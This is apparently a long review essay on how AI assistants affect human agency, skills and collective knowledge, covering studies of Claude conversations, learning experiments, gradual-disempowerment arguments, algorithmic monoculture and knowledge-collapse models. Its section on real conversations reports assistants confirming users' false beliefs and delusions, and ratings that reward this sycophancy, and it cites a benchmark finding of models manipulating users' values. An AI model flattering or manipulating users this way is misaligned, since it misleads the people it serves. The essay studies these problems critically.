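Puzzles with one right answer also differ from personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job. Lennart Luettgau led a British trial with 2,302 participants, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of that group later said they had followed its advice. That is a high rate, but many of them may have thought the advice over and agreed with it.

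### What real conversations with Claude show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm to users' agency in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. By the paper's definition, a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This can happen without her losing any ability.

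One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, against her own priorities. Or she might know her position and ask the assistant to write her public comment, but the comment fails to express it.

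By this definition, losing a skill is harmful only if a person needs it to see accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars isn't harmful if she has satellite navigation. Deference isn't automatically harmful either, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors.

Because a transcript seldom reveals what a user values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion.

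| Kind of distortion | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant encourages a false belief | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement | The user hands over moral judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on values | The user lets it make many decisions in different areas of life |

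Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers studied AI-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two appeared in more than one in 10,000. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use.

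In most cases of reality distortion, the assistant agreed with what the user already believed, and it seldom invented facts. In cases involving value judgements, users usually asked for a verdict, such as whether a partner was manipulative, and the assistant gave one. In cases involving actions, the assistant often wrote complete messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Some users later said they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had taken a distorted action, and in 0.048% they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. They found no such signs for value judgements.

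Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of them expressed regret. But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, which fits the idea that people don't notice this kind of harm.

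A company that tuned its assistant to these ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's own reward models had this effect, using 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did little to change the rate of disempowering answers.

The percentages are rough. When people rated some of the same conversations, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The rates also come from one company's users, and other assistants may behave differently.

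Transcripts can overstate or understate how much agency people lose. A man who sends an assistant's message to his landlord word for word may have checked it and found that it was exactly what he meant. Someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. The nurse who asks one question, reads that financial security comes first and closes the window would probably not appear in the figures. The study is therefore better at detecting dramatic dependence than the quiet adoption of someone else's priorities, which is what most of the critics fear.

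Potential for distortion also became more common over the year to late 2025, across more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### What happens to people's skills

The clearest evidence on skills comes from experiments in which people learn with or without AI and are then all tested without it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report one with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students practised mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version of that chatbot. The tutoring version had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

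| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books alone | Later exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Practice scores were a poor measure of learning. Students with the ordinary chatbot did better during practice and worse on the exam, when they no longer had it, but they did not think they had learnt less. The tutoring version avoided this loss but produced no measurable gain on the exam. The ordinary chatbot got only about half of the problems right, so wrong answers may partly explain why its students did worse. The tutoring version corrected those errors and also withheld solutions, so it's not clear which part of its design helped.

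Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study. In the main experiment, 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, learnt to use an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the programming about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

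Screen recordings showed that the developers' scores varied widely with how they used the assistant. Those who left all the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the code, averaged 65% or more, about the same as people without AI. However, the developers chose how to use the assistant, so keener learners may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

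AI can also improve learning. In a 2025 experiment by Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, 194 physics students at Harvard took one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. They learnt more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The test came straight after each lesson, so it doesn't show how much they remembered months later. An economic model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) counts the share of demanding steps that a person hands to AI, which it sets at zero for someone who uses AI only as a tutor or checker and still has to reason.

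All three experiments tested people who were learning a skill. There is less evidence about people who already had one. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found a growth that can turn into cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they had got used to the software pointing things out. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and a change in patients or workload may have contributed to the fall.

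*PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges between students and tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them and did worse on later supervised questions, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused either change. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar problem with comparing assignment and exam scores. In one of its pilot analyses, students scored far higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they couldn't. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

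*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, describes a possible cycle in which delegating work to AI makes people less able to do it alone, which gives them more reason to delegate next time. Students with more academic or AI experience did not necessarily use AI more responsibly. The cycle is plausible but unproven. Proving it would require following the same people long enough to see their skill fall and their use of AI rise in response.

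### The brain-recording study and its critics

The best-known study of lost skill is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written alone used it.

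The researchers reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. These participants also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. The effects partly persisted when they wrote unaided in the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues called this *cognitive debt*, after the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they release hurried code that they later have to fix.

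In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more cautious reading. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some of the analyses by essay topic relied on only two to four essays per group. The original researchers also ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the brain recordings without making clear how they had corrected for this, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance.

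The brain measure is difficult to interpret. A "significant connection" in the study is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections didn't necessarily have less brain activity. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without help. Lower connectivity could also reflect motivation or a change of strategy. The quoting results are also a problem for the theory that handing work to a tool creates a cognitive debt. Using a search engine should have created some debt too, but people who used one quoted as accurately as those with no help.

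A low sense of ownership may have been accurate, since ChatGPT had written part of the text. In the fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so three times, so practice could explain some of the difference. Stanković and colleagues conclude that the study gives no strong evidence that using AI harms performance. The experiments by Bastani and by Shen and Tamkin are much better evidence because they tested what people could do.

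### Why institutions might stop needing people

A person could lose influence even if they kept every skill and deferred to nobody. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to humanity as a whole without any AI system seizing power. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well.

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and the workers spend those wages on things they want. States educate and consult their citizens partly because they need taxes, labour and, in war, soldiers. Cultures that badly harm their members tend to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have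 through being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If everyone stopped working, it would lose most of its income, so it can't ignore them for long. Now suppose AI does most of the work and taxes on AI companies supply 90% of revenue. The same strike would cost the government at most 10% of its revenue. Citizens would still have their votes, but they would lose most of their power to pressure the government by refusing to cooperate.

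Competition drives the change. A company that keeps its staff on principle may lose business to one that replaces them with AI, and people have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI may soon do. If people lose influence in one area, they could also become less able to protect it in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI could use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Eventually, people might be unable to secure even food and land. Kulveit and colleagues regard that as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

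This argument doesn't depend on anyone finding AI objective. The finance minister in the example might think the machines are biased and still prefer the tax revenue they generate. A manager might distrust an AI's judgement but still replace a department with it because it costs a tenth as much. Sharma and colleagues point out that the process could happen with or without the distortions they measured. Even if everybody saw the facts clearly and acted on their own values, they could still be outcompeted.

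Deference to AI assistants could worsen the loss of influence people face as automation replaces their work. Once institutions no longer need that work, votes and laws become people's main protection, and these depend on people noticing the loss and deciding what they want done. If most voters asked assistants whether to worry about a new law on automation, and accepted the answer because it sounded impartial, they might all make the same mistake. This might happen even if the assistants were not working against them, simply because the assistants all tended to describe automation as a matter of efficiency.

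Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business but the people in them mostly just approve what the AI produces, important work could stop reflecting human values while people still appear to be doing it.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress. The assumption matters because partial automation could leave people with plenty of bargaining power. If AI did two-thirds of the work in a hospital but could not do the nursing, a nurses' strike would still close the hospital. AI's rapid improvement in recent years doesn't by itself show whether it will take over the remaining work.

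In a public discussion of the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the outcome was plausible if developers could make AI systems do what their users intend at little extra cost. People could then ask their own assistants how to protect their interests, and the assistants might detect the danger before people did. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued in the paper that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because competition between companies and states would continue to displace people.

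Greenblatt's objection is strong for people who own shares or land, or whose votes still count, because a loyal and capable assistant could help them use what they have. It is weaker for people with no job, savings or effective vote. The disagreement is therefore partly about who will own AI, and how much influence people will still have when they realise they need to use it.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough historical test, because their governments can also raise money without taxing many workers. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic, as the theory would predict. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined a longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and remains one. These cases suggest that institutions can outlast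 the dependence on taxpayers that helped to create them. But even oil states need people to run their offices, armies and hospitals, so they are not a full test of the argument.

### Designs that make people think first

Several remedies aim to prevent people from deferring to AI, and the simplest is to form a view before asking. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

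People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best kept them from following wrong suggestions. The designs also helped mainly those who already enjoyed thinking hard, so they may do least for the people most inclined to defer. People who commit to an answer first may also give good advice too little weight. In a weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who had already made a guess moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's estimate.

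For the nurse, forming a view first could mean writing down what she wants from the next ten years before she asks the assistant. If she has written "more time with the grandchildren" and the answer begins with six months' savings, she can see that the assistant put something else first. Nobody seems to have tested this for personal decisions.

An assistant could also question the user instead of supplying a conclusion. Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 204 people, who had to judge whether the reasons given for a claim supported it. An AI either explained whether the reasoning was sound or turned its explanation into a question. For example, if someone claimed that closing a high street to cars helps shops because sales rose after one town did it, the AI might ask whether a rise after the closure means that the closure caused it. People judged more accurately with questions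 than with explanations or with no help. However, the questions were based on explanations that already identified the flaw, so they pointed people to the right place. A question about the wrong thing could waste people's time or mislead them.

*Prober.ai* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the assistant asks students questions about their arguments and refuses to write or rewrite any text. This removes the temptation to copy, but a student could easily open an ordinary assistant in another window, so the design protects only students who want the protection or can't avoid it.

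Warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment but did not reduce the effect of biased autocomplete in the experiments led by Williams-Ceci. A reader who is reminded that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know which sentence to check. The feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment was much more specific, but an assistant can give such feedback only when it knows the right answer, and then it should have given that answer in the first place.

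### What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 describing how Claude should think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

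The document accepts reliance on AI if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and then Claude should just provide it. If the person has said that she wants to improve her own skills, Claude should help her do that. Anthropic also accepts that people can reasonably trust an AI they can't check, much as they trust a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the AI is reliable and they would trust it less if it stopped being reliable.

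This test works well for delegated tasks. The woman who wants her emails in order would certainly endorse the help. The test is harder to apply to judgements, because Claude usually has to guess what a user would endorse, often from a single question. The thumbs-up ratings are a poor guide, as Sharma's study found. Claude could ask, but a user who wants a quick answer may find the question irritating and switch to another company's assistant.

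Written aims also need to be checked against how assistants behave. In 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests of whether assistants asked clarifying questions, left important decisions to the user, encouraged learning, corrected misinformation, avoided manipulating users' values and kept social boundaries. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but were worst at avoiding manipulating users' values. A language model wrote the users' messages and graded the replies, so the tests can't show whether real people would have thought for themselves after reading those replies.

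## Why use that helps each person can cost the group

An assistant can improve every person's judgement and still make the group's judgement worse. Groups often rely on their members making different mistakes, and people who consult the same assistant are likely to share some of its mistakes.

### Averaging judgements that share an error

Suppose the town that may close its high street to cars asks 100 residents what percentage of shoppers drive there, and plans to average their answers. A typical answer is wrong by 10 percentage points. If the residents err independently, the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 1 point.

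Let σ be the typical error of one answer (its standard deviation). Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If people are no more likely to guess too high than too low, the average of n answers has the following variance, which is the square of its typical error:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The part divided by n shrinks as more people answer, but the other part doesn't, because asking more people can't remove a mistake they all share.

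Now suppose all 100 residents ask the same assistant before they answer. Their typical error falls to 5 points, but the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5. The variance of the average is 25 × (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 12.6, so the average is typically wrong by about 3.6 points. Each resident's estimate is typically more accurate than before, but the error in the town's average has more than tripled. Asking a million residents would reduce that error only to about 3.5 points.

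With these figures, the assistant improves the average for groups of fewer than seven people and worsens it for groups of more than seven. The result also depends on how independent people's errors were before they used the assistant. Real residents read the same local paper and sit in the same traffic, so their errors may already be correlated. If that correlation were above about 0.12, the assistant would improve the average even for 100 people. Evidence that AI makes people's errors more alike is therefore not enough to show that it makes a group's judgement worse.

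The formula applies when somebody pools the judgements, as a planning committee might, or a bank averaging its analysts' forecasts. It is no reason for the nurse to avoid an assistant, because she acts on her own answer. A typical error of 5 is better for her than one of 10, however many other nurses share it. A town that pools judgements could ask residents for their own estimates before they consult the assistant, and then add the assistant's answer as one more estimate.

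### Two firms that share a ranking

People who compete for the same things can hurt one another by relying on the same source, even if they never pool their judgements. Researchers call it a *monoculture* when many decision makers rely on the same system, or on systems that make similar mistakes. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

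In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or buy a ranking produced by an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. If both buy it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

An invented example, using one of the ranking rules they studied, shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. For a human evaluator, a ranking becomes half as likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. For the algorithm, it becomes 0.46 times as likely, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

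| This firm uses | If the other firm uses its own evaluator | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both firms buy it and get 6.18 each, when they would have got 6.21 each if neither had. If they share a ranking that puts the best candidate last, they both miss her. With separate evaluators, the firm that hires second evaluates the remaining candidates again and may notice her.

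Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two conditions. If two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must be better on average than the second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first judges candidates less accurately. When both hold, some algorithm is accurate enough for both firms to want to use it but not accurate enough to make up for losing a second opinion.

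The losses are often small. In the invented example, the firms lose about 0.5%, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples they lose about 4%. A better algorithm removes the loss. If each pair in the wrong order made a ranking 0.4 times as likely to be the algorithm's output, the two firms would get about 6.35 each and both would be better off using it. Under one standard ranking rule, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. But Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed severe cases, in which the firms lose money on the hires they make, though the best possible hires would earn them money.

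*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models. Both results are about the total value of the people hired, so they don't include the harm to an applicant whom a shared ranking underrates. A welder with an unusual CV might get an interview if ten employers read it separately, but not if they all ask the same assistant for a shortlist.

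### Whether diverse groups solve problems better

Critics of uniformity often cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, each person searches for a better solution in a particular way and eventually gets stuck. The next person then takes over, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution. Hong and Page assumed that no single person always finds the best solution, but that whenever a solution falls short of the best, someone in the population can improve it. They proved that, if the population and the groups are large enough, a randomly chosen group will outperform an equally large group of the best individual performers.

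The best performers in a very large population search for solutions in nearly the same way. They get stuck in the same places, so adding more of them doesn't help. A large random group includes people with every method of searching, so someone can always make progress when the others are stuck.

In a 2014 article in *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions and that the mathematics makes it seem better supported than it is. A group that includes everyone needed to reach the best solution will reach it, and a group of copies of one person will do no better than that person. Neither fact helps an employer decide between a diverse team of ten and the ten strongest applicants, who in practice won't be copies of one another.

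Thompson's criticism is fair, and it limits what critics of AI can take from the theorem. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) cites the theorem for the general claim that cognitively diverse groups outperform uniform ones on complex tasks, but the theorem does not prove this. It does show that individual ability can't make up for everyone getting stuck in the same place. A hundred engineers who all follow the same assistant's method would be closer to Hong and Page's group of copies than most real teams are. This would hurt their results only on problems that the assistant's method can't solve and that one of them could have solved another way.

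### Users who accept the default

The residents, firms and engineers all wanted answers that could be right or wrong. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) instead models tasks where people want different things, such as a more or less formal letter. In the model, people's preferences follow a bell curve, and the AI is given that curve. A user who tells the AI nothing gets the default, which is the average preference. She can get closer to what she wants by explaining her preferences, which takes effort, or she can do the whole task alone, which takes a fixed amount of effort. She picks the option with the smallest total of effort and mismatch between what she wanted and what she gets.

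People with common preferences accept the AI's default, those with less common ones explain what they want, and those with the most unusual preferences work without the AI. The AI changes people's work most when they are only just close enough to the average not to bother explaining. With the model's example settings, everyone within about 0.87 standard deviations of the average, or about 61% of people, accepts the default. Someone who wants a result 0.8 standard deviations above the average therefore gets the average, while someone who wants 2 explains this and gets about 1.6.

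The group's work therefore varies less than its members' preferences, although nobody has made a mistake. The AI in this model is perfect, and the users know exactly what it will do. Each user saves some effort by accepting a result that matches their preferences less closely, which seems worthwhile to them. Others are worse off later if developers train the next AI on what people produced. The training data then reflects a narrower range of preferences, so unusual users have to work harder to get what they want, and more of them give up explaining it.

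Castro and colleagues show that the result of this spiral depends on the people with the most unusual preferences. If everyone uses the AI and preferences have fixed limits, all the work eventually becomes identical. If preferences have no such limits, the work never becomes identical in a finite number of rounds, although variety may still shrink towards zero. If people can work without the AI, variety never falls below a certain level. In the simulations, variety rose and fell in cycles, as people with unusual tastes stopped using the AI and their own work made the next training set more varied.

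The model also includes two kinds of bias, which have different effects. An AI that leaves out rare preferences hurts mainly the people who hold them, since everyone else would accept the default anyway. An AI that leans slightly in one direction has little effect on people's overall welfare, but it shifts the work of everyone who uses it, even those who try to correct for the lean.

Developers can weaken the spiral by making it easier for people to explain what they want, for instance through saved instructions or voice input. They can also add human work to the training data, and the simulations suggest that the most distinctive work helps most. Developers already choose and filter their data, so the simplest version of the model, in which each AI learns only from the last round of work, probably exaggerates the danger.

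### Whether competition restores variety

Kleinberg and Raghavan suggested that if several algorithms were available, firms might choose different ones, giving up some accuracy for independence. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), Raghavan later argued that competing for customers or attention gives people a reason to be different, which works against the uniformity AI produces.

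Suppose two novelists can each write either an obvious plot that would sell 10,000 copies or a stranger one that would sell 7,000. If both write the same plot, they split its sales. Once the first has chosen the obvious plot, the second would sell only 5,000 copies with it, fewer than with the stranger one. An assistant that always suggests the obvious plot might do best in a test that judges each story on its own, but the second novelist would pay more for an assistant that suggests something else.

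Raghavan's formal model has the same feature. A system that performs best alone may be worth little in a competitive market, which favours systems that differ from one another. He tested the idea by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct answers that no other player has given. He concluded that homogenisation is unlikely to last in competitive markets.

This is a good reason to expect variety in novels and advertising, where customers notice repetition and sellers lose money by it, but a much weaker reason to expect variety in advice. The nurse gains nothing if her pension advice differs from another nurse's, so she won't pay for a more unusual assistant. Any public benefit from more varied career decisions would go mostly to people who aren't choosing the assistant. Competition between AI companies has also not yet stopped their models from giving similar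 answers and making some of the same mistakes, although researchers disagree about whether the similarity is growing.

### Cheap access to central views

The models so far take people's knowledge as given. Other models describe *knowledge collapse*, in which the knowledge a society holds and uses shrinks because people stop producing or seeking it.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a simulation in which knowledge forms a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The first option is like spending a week in an archive, and the second is like reading a two-paragraph summary. The 100 most recent samples make up what the public knows.

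People in the simulation can respond to a loss of rare ideas. They get a larger reward when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, and they learn from earlier rounds which source has led to larger rewards. If everyone neglects rare ideas, those ideas should become valuable, and some people should return to the archive to find them.

It does so only partly. Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves with no overlap. With his default settings, the distance was 0.09 when the AI sample cost as much as the full one, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price. (He describes the last distance as 3.2 times the first, but these figures make it more than four times.)

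The damage depends heavily on the settings. By default, the AI covers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, but little is lost when it covers ideas within two. People who learn faster which source is worth using can also make up for a larger discount.

In the model, knowledge keeps shrinking only if new generations arrive. Without them, the public loses some rare ideas and then the loss stops growing. In the default settings, a new generation arrives every ten rounds, assumes that what the public currently knows is all there is to know, and searches only within that range. This is like a trade in which the last people who remember a technique retire and their successors don't know there is anything to look for.

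Peterson calls his curve a metaphor, and he chose its settings instead of estimating them. The assumption that AI never supplies rare ideas is also too strong, because users can recover much of the missing variety by asking for several answers.

### Private answers and public knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) proposes a different mechanism. It distinguishes general knowledge, which many people can use, from knowledge of one person's circumstances. Suppose the boat restorer spends a week finding out why a hull leaks because he wants a dry boat. He also learns how an old sealant behaves in cold water, and after he mentions this on a forum, other restorers can use it. He doesn't consider their benefit when he decides how long to spend on the hull, so that benefit is a positive externality.

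An assistant that diagnoses the leak in a minute saves him the week, but he discovers nothing about the sealant. In the model, AI advice about a person's own case replaces effort, whereas general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile.

General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when manufacturers change their sealants. Let K be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the general facts. Let E be everyone's total effort, c the rate at which effort adds to the stock, and d the speed at which the world changes. The stock in the next period follows from this equation:

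1 / K(next) = 1 / (K + cE) + d

If d is 0.02, a stock of 25 stays level as long as people add 25 each period. If better assistants reduce the addition to 15, the stock settles at about 21, as long as people's effort falls no further. But Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowing one's own case is useless without general knowledge. As the stock shrinks, people benefit less from investigating their own cases, so they make less effort and the stock shrinks further.

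Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when they get less in return for it. Economists measure this as an *elasticity*. At an elasticity of 4, a 1% fall in the return to effort reduces effort by about 4%, and a 10% fall reduces it by about a third.

If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but a society that starts with any keeps some of it in the long run. If the elasticity is above 4, there is a tipping point. A society whose stock starts above the tipping point keeps a large stock, while one that starts below it gradually loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, so a stock that was once large enough to last may no longer be. Beyond a certain accuracy, the stock falls to zero however large it was at the start.

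Each generation in the model gains from better AI advice, given the general knowledge it inherits, but leaves less general knowledge to the next. Under a further technical assumption, long-run welfare is highest at some limited level of AI accuracy, possibly zero, and falls beyond that. This holds even when the elasticity is below 4, although the decline is then gradual. The paper proves only what would happen if people's effort responded strongly enough and the other assumptions held, although popular summaries claimed it had proved that AI would destroy human knowledge.

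The assumption that people need general knowledge to use the AI's advice deserves particular scrutiny. In the equations, the AI stays equally accurate however far the stock of general knowledge falls. After a collapse, the boat restorer would still get a precise diagnosis of his hull, but it would be worthless because nobody would know enough about boats to use it. A good assistant, though, could just tell him which sealant to buy and how to apply it. The assumption is more plausible for a doctor, who may have to recognise when a recommendation makes no sense for the patient.

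### Extensions and remedies

Acemoglu and colleagues tested some of their assumptions by relaxing them. In one extension, AI also helps people pool what they know, as a search engine does. General knowledge still shrinks as AI becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to offset the loss of effort. In another extension, AI produces some general knowledge itself, as systems that check their own mathematical proofs can. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though more accurate advice about individual cases still reduces it.

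A third extension makes public knowledge depend less on private effort. If people who halve their effort reduce their public contribution by only 29% instead of 50%, the elasticity needed for a tipping point rises from 4 to 8. Contributions could fall by less than effort if people mostly cut work that was of little use to others.

In the main model, better sharing of human knowledge always raises welfare because it makes each person's effort useful to more people. This increases the stock of knowledge and gives everyone more reason to learn. The design of the sharing systems also matters. According to *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, replacing several specialised AI systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with a single global one makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

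The more controversial remedy is to make AI less accurate on purpose. A summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Agentic AI here means systems that give advice on individual cases or act on it. The moratorium would let general knowledge recover past the tipping point, so a society already above that point could skip the moratorium.

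The cap would be hard to set. When sharing works very well and the elasticity is above 4, the best accuracy in the model is at least 80% of the accuracy that causes complete collapse. A regulator who set the cap a quarter too high could therefore allow the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent. A cap set too low would needlessly deny people good advice.

### Objections to the collapse model

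Five months after the model appeared, Kallel and El Louadi (July 2026) published a detailed critique of it, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They accept that a loss of public knowledge is a credible side effect of AI but think collapse is far from certain. Their most fundamental objection is that the model divides knowledge into two fixed kinds. It counts losses of those kinds but omits any new kinds that arise as people work with AI, so it may overstate the net loss.

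They also object that everything depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure, and they expect it to differ between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning even when a machine answers well. Someone who writes code only to finish a task may stop investigating once an assistant can do it. The model uses one elasticity for everybody, so it can't represent a society that keeps its medical knowledge but loses much of its shared knowledge about programming.

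Another objection is that AI already produces general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and makes them available to every biologist. They say that the model sets AI's contribution to general knowledge at zero, which is true of the main version but not of the extensions. A stronger objection is that AI could make each hour of human effort more useful to others. If an assistant turned the boat restorer's rough notes into a clear guide, he might spend less time on the hull and still teach more people.

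People might also use the time they save on harder problems, and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi think the mechanism would fail if this proved common. Their appeal to history is weaker. They point out that earlier warnings about writing, printing and calculators proved wrong, but concede that those tools mostly stored or passed on people's reasoning, whereas AI can replace some of it.

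They also doubt that anyone could enforce a cap on accuracy, since no company wants to make its product worse and no country wants to fall behind. They think narrower rules are more feasible, because some professions already restrict how people may give advice.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each generation of the model are identical and that generations never overlap. In real life, the nurse can teach a younger colleague before she retires, and some people investigate things because they enjoy it. Robbins argues that adding older people who pass on knowledge would change the model's main results about when collapse occurs. This seems plausible, but older people can pass on only what they learnt, and the main danger in the model is that people will stop learning new things.

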